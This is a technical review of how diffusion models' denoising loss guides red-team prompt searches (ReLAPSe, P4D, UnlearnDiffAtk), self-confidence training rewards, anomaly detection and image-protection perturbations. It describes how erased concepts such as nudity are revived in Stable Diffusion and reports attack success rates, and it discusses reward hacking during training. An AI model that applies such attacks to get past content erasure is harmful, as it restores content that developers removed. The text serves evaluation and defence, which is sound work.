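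Kolton and colleagues appear to use the same set of noise draws and noise levels for every prompt in a group, since neither the noise nor the noise levels have a prompt index in their equations. The paper doesn't state this outright, and the instructions they published with their code don't mention it.

Subtracting the empty prompt's error helps if each prompt gets its own draws, because a hard set of draws raises both errors and much of the excess cancels. With the invented figures used earlier for shared and separate noise, and 12 separate draws per prompt, the measured gap between two prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.0082 without the subtraction and 0.0012 with it. Using the same draws for every prompt would reduce it to 0.0008 without running the empty prompt.

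Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, especially for the shared version, because it keeps detailed pictures, which have larger errors, from dominating the training. But when the eight prompts are about equally good, their rewards differ mostly because of sampling error, and the division scales those differences up to the size of real ones. Kolton and colleagues argue that GRPO amplifies "subtle but consistent improvements" even when rewards are noisy. That is plausible over many groups, because random errors average out, but within one group GRPO amplifies the noise just as much.

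### How well the searches work

Kolton and colleagues tested ReLAPSe on versions of Stable Diffusion from which various methods had erased nudity, Van Gogh's style or an object. They judged the pictures with the same classifiers as Zhang and colleagues. On ESD models that had lost Van Gogh's style, the per-instance version of ReLAPSe succeeded in 44% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 32%, where success meant that the style classifier ranked Van Gogh first. With 50 prompts, the number Zhang and colleagues used, that difference would be six prompts. When Van Gogh only had to be in the top three, the rates were 94% and 76%.

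The nudity results show a wider spread. All the figures in this table are success rates in percent.

| Erasure method | Original prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReLAPSe, per instance | ReLAPSe, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.4 | 73.2 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| UCE | 21.8 | 79.6 | 98.6 | 50.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7 | 21.8 | 93.7 | 84.5 |
| ScissorHands | 0.0 | 6.3 | 62.7 | 4.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 2.1 | 19.0 | 0.0 |

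The per-instance version is far ahead on all five methods. The shared version beats UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD and AdvUnlearn but falls behind on the other three, and on three more methods that Kolton and colleagues tested. It never succeeded on EraseDiff. The shared version also trained on all the reference images, so even its good results probably don't show how well it would work on a new one.

The per-instance version of ReLAPSe doesn't always lead either. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk did slightly better against one erasure method, with 77% to 74%, and P4D against another, with 98% to 96%. (The 77% is odd, since no whole number of successes out of 50 gives it.) ZIUM, an attack published in 2025, revived Van Gogh's style on ESD in 86% of cases, compared with 44% for ReLAPSe. On churches, ReLAPSe did better, with 96% to ZIUM's 62%. Kolton and colleagues class ZIUM among the attacks that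 get no direct feedback from the erased model's visual side. They wrongly put P4D in the same class, since P4D follows the gradient of the erased model's noise predictions. If they are right about ZIUM, though, a search can do very well on style without any denoising loss.

It is also hard to tell how much of ReLAPSe's success comes from its reward. The per-instance version trains for at most 1,000 steps and stops early if the language model produces a prompt that makes the erased model draw the unwanted content, which requires checking generated pictures during the search. With eight prompts per step, a search could score up to 8,000 prompts for one reference image, and the stopping rule would catch a prompt that succeeded by luck. Sampling several prompts per case at evaluation also gives the classifier several chances to be wrong. The shared version trains without early stopping, so it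 tests the reward more cleanly, but its weaker results could come from either the lack of early stopping or its harder task.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how often chance alone would succeed. They added random words to each of 142 prompts, with a budget of 40 tries, the same as the number of steps in their own search. On nudity-erased ESD, 20.42% of the original prompts (29) already worked. Random words raised this to 57.75% (82) and the loss-guided search to 76.05% (108), so random words achieved about two thirds of the improvement without using the loss. Chin and colleagues' random control looks much weaker, at 14.13%, compared with 47.19% for the version of P4D that also kept the original words. However, the control had one random prompt per case, while P4D could choose among 60. Kolton and colleagues' results tables have no comparable control, such as an untrained language model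 with the same number of tries. Such a model might do fairly well, since it receives the original prompt and could reword it.

Comparisons between attacks are even less reliable, because Kolton and colleagues copied most of their baseline figures from other papers, and the copied figures are inconsistent. P4D's success rate for churches on ESD is 56% in one of their tables and 20% in another. For Van Gogh's style on a model erased with the Forget-Me-Not method, it is 54% and 4%. The higher figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the lower ones from Yook and colleagues, who introduced ZIUM. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues reran both older attacks in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) and got a third set of results. For churches on ESD, the three sets compare as follows, in percent:

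| Source of the figures | Original prompt | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| Yook and colleagues, copied by Kolton and colleagues | 14 | 20 | 66 |
| Beerens and colleagues | 20.2 | 24.6 | 4.8 |

ReLAPSe reports 96% on this test, which is 40 or 76 points above P4D, depending on the table. Beerens and colleagues gave every method a much longer prompt to optimise, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk originally added a few tokens to an existing prompt. They also used a different judge and reported the share of individual pictures that showed the concept. An attack's success rate therefore depends on the prompt length, the starting point, the number of tries and the counting rule, as well as on the attack itself. Here those settings moved the result by more than 50 points.

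### What the reward verifies

A high reward shows that one prompt helps the erased model predict the noise in one picture better than another prompt does, but not that the model will draw the concept. Kolton and colleagues implicitly accept this in their stopping rule, which ends the search when a suitable picture appears, whatever the reward.

One reason for the gap is that scoring starts from a noisy image of a real church, while drawing starts from pure noise. Except at the highest noise levels, the building's outline is still partly visible during scoring, so the model only has to continue from it. When drawing, the model has to produce that outline itself. A prompt might therefore help the model finish a partly visible church without leading it to draw one from noise. The program also uses guidance for drawing but not for scoring.

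The reward also covers the whole picture, and the concept may occupy only a small part of it. Imagine a reference photograph in which a chapel takes up 10% of the latent, and grass and sky take up the rest. The model's error is 0.200 everywhere under the empty prompt. One prompt describes the grass and sky, and reduces the error there by 3%. Another revives the chapel and reduces the error on it by 15%, with no effect elsewhere. The average improvements are

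$$0.9 \times 0.03 \times 0.200 = 0.0054 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 0.15 \times 0.200 = 0.0030$$

The scenery prompt gets the higher reward although it has nothing to do with churches. These numbers are invented, but Clark and Jaini suspected the same mechanism when a diffusion classifier ranked the colour of the largest object above a correct description.

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, raise a related objection to an erasure method that trains on denoising errors. They argue that the denoising space "primarily captures low-level visual structure", so a model made worse at denoising a concept may still draw it, only with poorer image quality. They make this point while reviewing earlier work, citing another paper rather than their own experiments. If they are right, the same problem affects the search, because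 lowering the denoising error need not restore the concept's meaning.

The choice of picture may matter less than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues attacked ESD, which builds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with reference images from either version 1.4 or version 2.1. Success rates were similar, at 76.05% and 73.94% for nudity, 32% and 34% for Van Gogh's style, and 60% with both for churches. They also show working examples with pictures from the internet, so the reference image doesn't have to come from the model that the concept was erased from. But all of these pictures show the concept clearly, and the test didn't vary how much of the frame the concept fills or what surrounds it. A tester could check a suspicious prompt by scoring it again on a similar picture without the concept. If a church prompt scores just as well on a picture of an empty field, it is probably describing the field.

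This makes the search less effective, because it favors prompts that describe the background and may miss those that revive the erased concept. It does not inflate the success rates, because a classifier checks the finished pictures and should reject one that shows only background, such as a field.

The tester also has to know the concept in advance and have a picture of it. This is easy for a published list of erased concepts, and Kolton and colleagues generate their reference images from a list of prompts. But the method cannot search for unwanted content that nobody has thought to name. Even for a named concept such as nudity, it tests how well the model can recover certain pictures, which may not cover everything the developer meant to remove.

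### When the search finds nothing

If the judge is right, a single prompt that brings a concept back proves that the model can still draw it. A failed search is evidence only about the prompts it tried, but developers tend to read low success rates as evidence of erasure. Chatthee and colleagues measure the robustness of nudity erasure with UnlearnDiffAtk and one other attack, and write that a lower success rate "indicates stronger erasure robustness". It may, but a lower rate could also result from a poor search.

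A low attack success rate can make an erased model look safer than it is. AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts, and UnlearnDiffAtk revived nudity in only 21.8% of cases. The per-instance version of ReLAPSe then reached 93.7% on the same kind of erased model. The model retained no more of the concept than before, so the low figure had mostly reflected the weakness of UnlearnDiffAtk's search.

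Beerens and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the search. Their attack, RECORD, uses P4D's loss to match the original model's noise predictions but searches for the prompt differently. P4D adjusts a continuous representation of the prompt and moves it to the nearest real words. RECORD tries replacements for one token at a time and accepts one only if it lowers the loss on a fixed set of noisy images, which is the same for every candidate. On ESD models with Van Gogh's style erased, P4D succeeded in 6.6% of pictures and RECORD in 64.0%. On AdvUnlearn models with churches erased, the figures were 7.0% and 57.0%, compared with 1.6% for the original prompt. With much the same loss and the same judge, the better search showed that erasure that had looked good under P4D was poor.

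The judge in this test was itself a diffusion classifier, which complicates the result. Beerens and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 2.1 choose among about 50 labels by comparing denoising losses. If images with a low loss under one diffusion model also tend to have a low loss under another, the attack that lowers the loss furthest would gain the most from this judge. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but results from an unrelated classifier would be more convincing.

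RECORD can fail too. On garbage trucks erased with ScissorHands, it succeeded in 1.0% of pictures, while the original prompt succeeded in 9.2%. An attack that does worse than typing the concept's name has failed as a search, so its 1.0% is no evidence that the model can no longer draw garbage trucks. In Beerens and colleagues' tables, the two older attacks also often do worse than the original prompt. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Concept Score Relearning*, on several models that drew nudity again after further training. Because that training changes the weights, it shows how easily the concept can be restored, not that a prompt could have reached it.

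One of Chin and colleagues' baselines optimised the prompt's continuous representation directly, without restricting it to real words. Its search space included every prompt available to P4D, which used prompts of the same length but was restricted to real words. Yet on nudity-erased ESD, the baseline succeeded in only 13.32% of cases, while P4D succeeded in 50.65%. The baseline must therefore have missed working prompts in the space it searched.

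Sometimes a safety mechanism hinders the search for prompts more than it blocks the prompts themselves. Chin and colleagues tested systems that steer the model away from unwanted content during image generation, using a text filter that also changes the noise predictions. On one such system, P4D found working prompts for 25.67% of cases with the filter on during the search and 40.98% with it off. The filter was on for the final test both times. Leaving it on during the search had distorted the loss that guided P4D, so the lower figure gave what they call "a false sense of safety".

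If a search fails to revive the concept, its success rate is zero, but a record of how far the loss fell can help the tester interpret the failure. If the loss hardly fell, the search may have been too weak, and the tester should try a different one before drawing conclusions about the model. If the loss fell a long way, the search probably found prompts for the background, or prompts that help the model finish a picture but not begin one.

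## Rewarding a model for denoising its own images well

The searches for erased concepts compared prompts on a fixed picture. Some recent training methods instead fix the prompt, have the model generate several pictures from it, and use the model's own denoising loss to decide which are better. These methods are meant to improve the pictures, not to red-team the model, but a tester may be tempted to rank outputs the same way. Because the pictures differ, a low loss may mean that a picture fits the prompt, or only that it has little detail to predict.

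### Self-confidence as a reward

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, introduced a method of this kind called SOLACE. They developed it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model. The model draws 16 pictures for one prompt. The training program then adds new noise to each finished latent, at five noise levels with eight draws of noise each, and has the model predict that noise from the noisy latent and the prompt. A picture's self-confidence is

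$$S = -\log \text{MSE}(c)$$

where $\text{MSE}(c)$ is the mean squared error of the prediction with the prompt. The program rescales the scores at each noise level to a common spread, averages them over the levels, and uses the result as the reward in GRPO. Training therefore makes a picture more likely if the model denoises it better than the others in its group.

Kim and Cho reasoned that a model trained on real pictures with captions should be best at denoising pictures that look real and match their caption. To support this, they generated pictures in ten steps without guidance, ten steps with guidance, and twenty steps with guidance. The pictures visibly improved from each setting to the next, and the average self-confidence also rose.

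In the paper's tests, the training raised the model's score on GenEval from 0.65 to 0.71. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether pictures show the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. On a text-rendering test, in which a program compares the lettering in each picture with the requested words, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.67. Scores from models that predict human preferences barely changed. PickScore, for example, went from 22.34 to 22.41, and HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.278. But in a user study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses, people preferred SOLACE's pictures to the base model's, both for realism and appeal and for their match with the prompt.

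Kim and Cho also claim that SOLACE reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. Their main example is a model that other researchers trained to raise its PickScore. They report that this training cut the model's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.54, and that further training with SOLACE raised it to 0.77 but lowered the PickScore from 23.50 to 22.73.

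Lee and colleagues measured public versions of these models and got a different result. The model trained on PickScore had a GenEval score of 0.75, above the base model's 0.69, so there was no drop to reverse. After further training with SOLACE, its GenEval score was 0.72, and its text-rendering score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.68. All eight of their measures moved toward the base model's values. This looks more like SOLACE undoing part of the earlier training, both good and bad, than curing reward hacking.

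### Plain pictures score best

GRPO only compares pictures made from the same prompt, so Lee and colleagues tested self-confidence on such groups. They had the same base model draw 16 pictures for each test prompt, and used GenEval's official evaluator and the text-reading program to determine which pictures were better. They then took every pair of pictures with the same prompt but different results. The concordance is the share of these pairs in which the better picture had the higher self-confidence, and random guessing would give 0.5.

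Self-confidence did no better than chance, with a concordance of 0.48 on GenEval and 0.51 on text rendering. It tracked image complexity, which Lee and colleagues estimated from the size of each picture as a PNG file. PNG compression is lossless, so a flat blue sky makes a small file and a crowded street a large one. Within a group, the correlation between self-confidence and log file size was −0.75 on GenEval and −0.74 on text rendering, so self-confidence mostly ranked pictures by how plain they were. File size itself had almost no relation to correctness, with a concordance of 0.53 on GenEval and 0.50 on text rendering.

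This doesn't contradict Kim and Cho's comparison of three ways to generate pictures. They varied the number of steps and the guidance, which can turn a poor picture into a good one, and self-confidence may well detect such large differences in quality. The pictures in a GRPO group all come from the same settings, so they don't have those large differences.

Kim and Cho recognised that their reward might favour pictures that are probable whatever the prompt. They argued that computing the error with the prompt reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The reduction is tiny. When Lee and colleagues computed self-confidence with the empty prompt instead, the new scores correlated at 0.999 with the old ones within each group. On the base model's own pictures, the typical error was about 0.374 with the empty prompt and 0.367 with the real one. The prompt therefore removes only 2% of the error,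 which can hardly affect the ranking because the pictures differ in difficulty by much more than that.

Self-confidence did slightly better under the actual training conditions, which used weaker guidance and different prompts. Its concordance was 0.550 on GenEval and 0.522 on text rendering, but its correlation with complexity was still −0.72 and −0.65.

### The same failure in anomaly detection

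Researchers had met this problem years earlier in anomaly detection, which aims to flag inputs unlike the training data. An obvious method is to train a generative model on normal data and flag anything to which it gives a low likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this with Glow, a model that computes likelihoods exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model then gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, a kind of picture it had not been trained on, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers took 2.389 bits per value to encode and the CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image.

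Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers the higher likelihood. Glow's likelihoods are exact, so removing the loose bounds and altered weights that separate a denoising loss from a likelihood would not fix the problem.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) traced the effect to image complexity in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single flat colour, and the likelihood rose steadily. Across a dozen sets of images, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. They remark that using file size instead of likelihood would give almost the same result.

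They subtracted the compressed size, in bits per value, from the model's own code length. They report results as AUROC, which is the same as concordance, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image. For Glow and the house numbers, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083, far worse than chance, to 0.950. It did much less when the anomalies were about as detailed as the normal images. For CIFAR-100, which has other categories of similar small photographs, it raised the AUROC of a second model, PixelCNN++, only from 0.526 to 0.535. Removing the effect of complexity leaves whatever else the likelihood measures, which is sometimes very little.

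A related remedy compares the likelihoods from two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that were missing from the training data. The likelihood from one model detected this DNA poorly, with an AUROC of 0.626, because it depended heavily on the share of G and C letters in a sequence. They trained a second model on sequences with some letters replaced at random, so that it learned these general proportions but few of the specific patterns. The ratio of the two likelihoods worked better than the first model's likelihood alone, because the general proportions affected both models about equally and largely cancelled.

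There is also a more general reason why the most probable picture needn't look normal. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, distinguish the inputs that a model typically produces from those to which it gives the highest probability density. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but you would almost certainly never see it. Real sequences have about 600 heads, because although each of them is less probable than the all-heads sequence, there are vastly more of them.

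In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for images to which diffusion models assign unusually high probability. They ran ordinary generation down to a chosen noise level, then finished the image without the random noise that the sampler normally adds at each step. On CIFAR-10, the result was more probable than any of the 512 images they finished in the ordinary way from the same noisy image. On larger images, leaving out the added noise from a high noise level onward tended to give blank images. Doing so from a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and from a low level it gave blurry pictures.

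Blurring a photograph of a face also raised its likelihood every time, and more blur raised it further. Karczewski and colleagues report a 97% correlation between likelihood and the amount of information in a picture, again measured by PNG size. But they blurred six of every seven pictures in that test, which probably made the correlation stronger than it would be for ordinary pictures. The correlation of −0.75 that Lee and colleagues found is weaker but more worrying for a tester, because it comes from pictures that one model generated from one prompt.

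### Cancelling the difficulty

To remove most of the effect of complexity, Lee and colleagues propose CANDOR, a reward that replaces self-confidence with the log-ratio described earlier:

$$D = \log \text{MSE}(\varnothing) - \log \text{MSE}(c)$$

If a picture's difficulty multiplies both errors by the same factor, it cancels in $D$, but in $S$ it easily outweighs the prompt's contribution. For example, if the prompt removes 3% of the error in one picture and 1% in another, the second picture still gets the higher self-confidence when it is just over 2% easier to denoise.

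The empty prompt therefore matters here, unlike in a search such as ReLAPSe, where the picture is fixed. Lee and colleagues use the same noisy latents for both predictions.

| Score | Correlation with complexity (GenEval / text) | Concordance (GenEval / text) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence, $S$ | −0.75 / −0.74 | 0.48 / 0.51 |
| Log-ratio, $D$ | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
| $S + D$ | −0.47 / −0.46 | 0.57 / 0.60 |

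The log-ratio's concordance was 0.60 and 0.63 after any remaining effect of file size was removed statistically. Adding self-confidence back restored much of the bias towards plain pictures and made the ranking worse.

The comparison can also use an unrelated prompt rather than an empty one. When Lee and colleagues took one from the same benchmark, the concordance was 0.62 on GenEval and 0.61 on text rendering. Any prediction made without the right prompt seems to work as a measure of difficulty, much like the background model that Ren and colleagues trained on scrambled DNA.

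The noise level matters more. At the lowest level that Lee and colleagues used, the log-ratio was close to chance (0.52 and 0.51). Leaving out the two lowest levels raised the overall concordance to 0.62 on GenEval and 0.65 on text rendering. This fits Goodier and Campbell's finding in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) that an image's complexity affects a diffusion model's likelihood bound most at low noise. Lee and colleagues kept all five levels in training to match SOLACE's recipe, so they didn't train with the best version of their score.

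Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the cancellation is exact only if difficulty multiplies both errors by the same factor. Some kinds of detail might instead add the same amount to each. If a picture has errors of 0.200 without the prompt and 0.190 with it, $D$ is 0.051. Adding a patch of random gravel that raises both errors by 0.200 lowers $D$ to 0.025, although the prompt still reduces the error by 0.010. A score with this flaw would still favour plain backgrounds. The measured correlations with complexity are slightly positive, so the effect doesn't seem to dominate in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but it could in another model or with other kinds of picture.

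### Training on the two scores

Self-confidence consistently scores plain pictures higher, so GRPO pushes the model toward them even though the reward's ranking is at chance level. A reward that was pure noise would push the model in no particular direction. Lee and colleagues trained the same base model twice for 2,000 iterations on text-rendering prompts, changing only the reward. They also measured the checkpoint (the set of trained weights) that Kim and Cho released.

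| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | Average PNG size in KiB (GenEval / text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.687 | 0.626 | 334 / 377 |
| Retrained on self-confidence | 0.474 | 0.446 | 213 / 203 |
| Public SOLACE checkpoint | 0.692 | 0.626 | not given |
| CANDOR | 0.706 | 0.704 | 374 / 418 |

The model retrained on self-confidence got worse on every measure used, and its pictures shrank to between about half and two thirds of their former file size, as the correlation with complexity would predict. A similar pattern appeared with a different type of image generator. According to Lee and colleagues, the IRIS method trains that generator to be *less* certain of its own output, because the method's developers had noticed that very certain models drew simple, uniform pictures.

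CANDOR's largest gain was in text rendering, the task that supplied its training prompts. Human-preference scores also rose, PickScore from 22.37 to 22.56 and HPSv2.1 from 0.283 to 0.297. Its image files grew by about a tenth, so the log-ratio may push the model slightly towards detail.

These gains could be less than they seem, because CANDOR might have taught the model to imitate stronger guidance, which exaggerates the same difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. To check this, Lee and colleagues tested the base model at five guidance scales. Its best text-rendering score was 0.644, well below CANDOR's 0.704. On GenEval, its best score was 0.690 and CANDOR's was 0.706, which they call comparable.

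The other is that a model can raise $D$ by getting worse at denoising without the prompt, which improves nothing. To check this, Lee and colleagues had the trained model denoise a fixed set of the base model's pictures. Its errors were nearly the same as before training, and the error under the empty prompt had fallen slightly, so the model hadn't damaged its unprompted predictions on those pictures. The test can't rule out that the model had learned to draw new kinds of pictures on which its unprompted predictions happen to be bad.

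CANDOR also can't replace a reward aimed at a specific goal. When Lee and colleagues applied it to a model that others had trained on GenEval, the GenEval score fell from 0.94 to 0.92, though most other measures improved. All of their experiments start from one base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and how well the ratio ranks pictures may depend on the model. The method also needs a model that can predict without a prompt, which most current text-to-image models can do.

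### Why one run collapsed and the other did not

The public SOLACE checkpoint was trained with the same reward that ruined the retrained model, but it shows neither that damage nor the gains that Kim and Cho reported. On GenEval, they measured an increase from 0.65 to 0.71, while Lee and colleagues measured 0.687 for the base model and 0.692 for the checkpoint. The two teams' scores for the base model differ by more than half of the reported gain. On text rendering, their scores for the base model are close (0.61 and 0.626), but neither paper explains why their scores for the checkpoint differ more (0.67 and 0.626).

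Both teams used almost identical training recipes, with the same prompts, group size, learning rate, number of iterations and penalty for diverging from the base model. Lee and colleagues say that only the type of GPU differed from the settings reported for SOLACE, but the papers also describe two calculations differently.

Kim and Cho use the same noise draws for all the pictures in a group, while Lee and colleagues draw new noise for each picture. This difference probably isn't the cause. Separate draws add random error to the rewards, which should weaken any consistent push, including one towards plain pictures. Shared draws would, if anything, help the training program pick out the plain pictures more precisely.

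The other calculation is the standard deviation in GRPO, which Kim and Cho's formula calculates over the group and Lee and colleagues calculate over the whole batch. With the batch version, a group whose pictures vary widely in complexity produces larger updates than a group of similar pictures, which could speed up the drift towards plain ones. But both teams built on the Flow-GRPO training method, and Lee and colleagues say its code uses the batch version, so Kim and Cho may have used that version too, despite their formula.

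The most likely explanation is that SOLACE's settings are close to the point at which training collapses. Several of Kim and Cho's own runs failed. When they trained on more than the last 60% of the generation steps, or generated the training pictures without guidance, self-confidence rose sharply and the pictures lost their texture, despite the penalty for straying from the base model. With groups of 32 pictures instead of 16, GenEval fell to 0.61 and text rendering to 0.51. If such modest changes can ruin a run, a different GPU or random seed might do so too. Repeating the training with several seeds, and recording the pictures' file size throughout, would show how often the reward leads to collapse. Lee and colleagues describe only one run on self-confidence, which proves that collapse can happen but not that it usually does.

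### What a concordance of 0.6 allows

The log-ratio is too unreliable to justify accepting or rejecting a single picture. It picks the better of two pictures about 60% of the time, a concordance of 0.60. If the scores of correct and incorrect pictures follow bell curves of equal width, the centres of the curves are only 0.36 standard deviations apart, so the curves mostly overlap. If half of the pictures are also correct, the best cut-off classifies 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. At a concordance of 0.63, it classifies 59% correctly.

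Averages are much more reliable. Under the same assumptions, the mean score of 100 correct pictures is higher than that of 100 incorrect ones about 99% of the time. Training adds up small updates from thousands of groups, so the random errors mostly cancel and the small bias toward correct pictures remains. Self-confidence can do so much damage for the same reason, since its bias toward plain pictures is also consistent and is far stronger.

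Choosing the best of a group falls somewhere in between. If eight of 16 pictures are correct, the one with the highest log-ratio is correct about two thirds of the time.

These figures apply only to pictures generated from the same prompt, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether a single cut-off would work across prompts. Their evaluators also make mistakes, and random mistakes pull the measured concordance towards 0.5, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

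### Ranking outputs in a red-team test

A tester might generate 1,000 pictures with a model that is supposed to have forgotten churches, but have time to look at only 50. Ranking the pictures from lowest to highest plain denoising loss would put empty skies, fog and blank walls at the top. Churches with towers and carved stone would probably be near the bottom, so the tester might wrongly conclude that the erasure had worked.

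The log-ratio should do better. If 100 of the 1,000 pictures show a church, 50 pictures chosen at random will include about five of them. With a concordance of 0.60 and the bell curves assumed above, the 50 with the highest log-ratio would include about nine. That would usefully save the tester time, but the tester would still miss the other 91.

Lee and colleagues tested an ordinary model, so it is unknown whether the log-ratio would reach 0.60 on an erased one. After erasure, the word "church" may no longer help the model denoise a church, even one it has just generated, and the log-ratio would then miss the church. A tester who also has the original model could compute both errors with that model instead, since its predictions for the word are intact.

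The same problem affects comparisons between models. If one erasure method leaves a model drawing flatter pictures than another, that model will probably have a lower loss on its own output, regardless of how much of the concept it retains. File size provides an easy check in both cases. If sorting the pictures by loss gives nearly the same order as sorting them by PNG size, the loss is mainly measuring how plain they are.

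## Raising the loss to spoil a model's output

The methods described so far look for prompts or pictures that give a low denoising loss. Image-protection tools usually make small changes to a picture that raise the loss. The owner uses such a tool before posting the picture, hoping that anyone who uses a diffusion model to imitate or edit it will get poor results. Here, the loss is a proxy for the quality of images that somebody else will make later, often with a retrained model.

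### Making a picture hard to denoise

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, introduced one of the first of these tools, AdvDM. It looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the denoising loss most while keeping every colour value within $\varepsilon$ of the original:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

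Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the changed picture, $x + \delta$. The program draws noise and a noise level, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and moves each colour value by 1/255 of the full range in the direction that raises the loss. It does this 40 times, keeping each value within 8/255 of the original, or about 3% of the range.

Liang and colleagues wanted to make the picture improbable under the model. They couldn't compute its probability, so they raised the training loss instead. But a high loss doesn't prove that a picture is improbable, and likelihood is a poor guide to picture quality anyway.

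The method still worked when tested against textual inversion, which imitates a set of pictures by learning a new "word" for them without changing the model's weights. With 100 photographs of aeroplanes, protection raised the FID of the imitations from 54 to 186 (higher is worse). Precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that could pass for members of the original set, fell from 0.66 to 0.04. With 1,000 steps instead of 40, the FID reached 212. So when the imitator uses the same model with the same weights, spending more steps on raising the loss does make the output worse.

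Other imitators retrain the model. DreamBooth, for example, adjusts an image model's weights using a few photographs of one person. The owner of the photographs chooses how to alter them before this retraining, so any loss computed at that stage comes from a model that the imitator won't end up using.

A high loss may not hinder retraining, since it leaves more error for the training to correct. A painting in an unfamiliar style may also start with a high loss, and people use retraining to teach models such styles.

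Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) tried to anticipate the retraining in *Anti-DreamBooth*. Their best method alternates between retraining a stand-in model and changing the photographs to raise that model's loss. They would have preferred to reduce the quality of the final images directly, but they found no single measure that covered distortion, missing faces and the wrong person's face, so they used the loss instead. *StyleProtect* (2025) alternates in the same way, but retrains only four layers that respond strongly to style.

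The protection worked well when the imitator trained as expected. Forty participants looked at sets of six generated images and counted those of good quality and those showing the right person. Protection reduced the average count from 4.72 to 0.42 for quality and from 3.70 to 1.16 for identity. It also worked when the changes were computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the imitator retrained version 2.1. The face-recognition score was then 0.31, compared with 0.33 when both steps used version 2.1 and 0.63 without protection.

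### Attacking the encoder

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, protected pictures without using the denoising loss. Their tool, PhotoGuard, attacks the encoder, the network that compresses a picture into its latent. It solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

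where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $z_{\text{target}}$ might be the latent of a plain gray image. The picture looks almost unchanged to a person, but the diffusion model receives something close to the latent of a gray square.

They also tried an attack that needs more compute and pushes the final edited image towards a chosen target. Across 60 edits, they measured the FID between edits of protected pictures and edits of the originals. It was 83 when they added only random noise, 131 with the encoder attack and 168 with the attack on the final image. The attack on the final image therefore changed the edits most, but a different edit isn't always a worse one.

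### Which part of the model fails

Raising the loss protects a picture only if the higher loss makes the model learn or edit it badly, and if people find the resulting images useless. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) assumes the first condition, stating that optimising the changes to a picture "hinders the model's ability to learn accurate representations".

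Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, found that AdvDM works mostly through the encoder, even though its objective is to raise the denoiser's error. Relative to the scale of each space, the changes to the latent were up to about ten times larger than the changes to the picture. When they decoded the protected latent without any denoising, the result already had the same strange colours or blur as the edited image. When they attacked the latent directly, allowing much larger changes than in the picture, the denoiser's predictions in their examples remained reasonable, so AdvDM seems to spoil the latent without disrupting the denoiser itself.

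They then reversed the objective and lowered the denoising loss, which also spoiled the edits, by blurring them. Xue and colleagues suggest that lowering the loss moves a picture towards the average of the training data. This fits the fact that these models tend to predict plain pictures easily. In a survey, 53 people ranked protections by strength, with five points for the strongest and one for the weakest. The last column of the table gives Xue and colleagues' own rough rating, out of three, of how well each method resists textual inversion.

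| Protection | Denoising loss | FID of edits | Survey score | Against textual inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 62 | 1.16 | not rated |
| AdvDM | raised | 252 | 2.03 | 3 |
| PhotoGuard | not targeted | 342 | 3.23 | 2 |
| SDS(−) | lowered | 206 | 4.34 | 1 |

People rated SDS(−), which lowers the loss, as the best protection against editing, but it scored worse than both other methods on FID. Against textual inversion, where the imitator learns from the pictures, SDS(−) was the weakest of the three and AdvDM the strongest. So spoiling an edit doesn't require a high loss, although raising the loss may still work better against some kinds of imitation.

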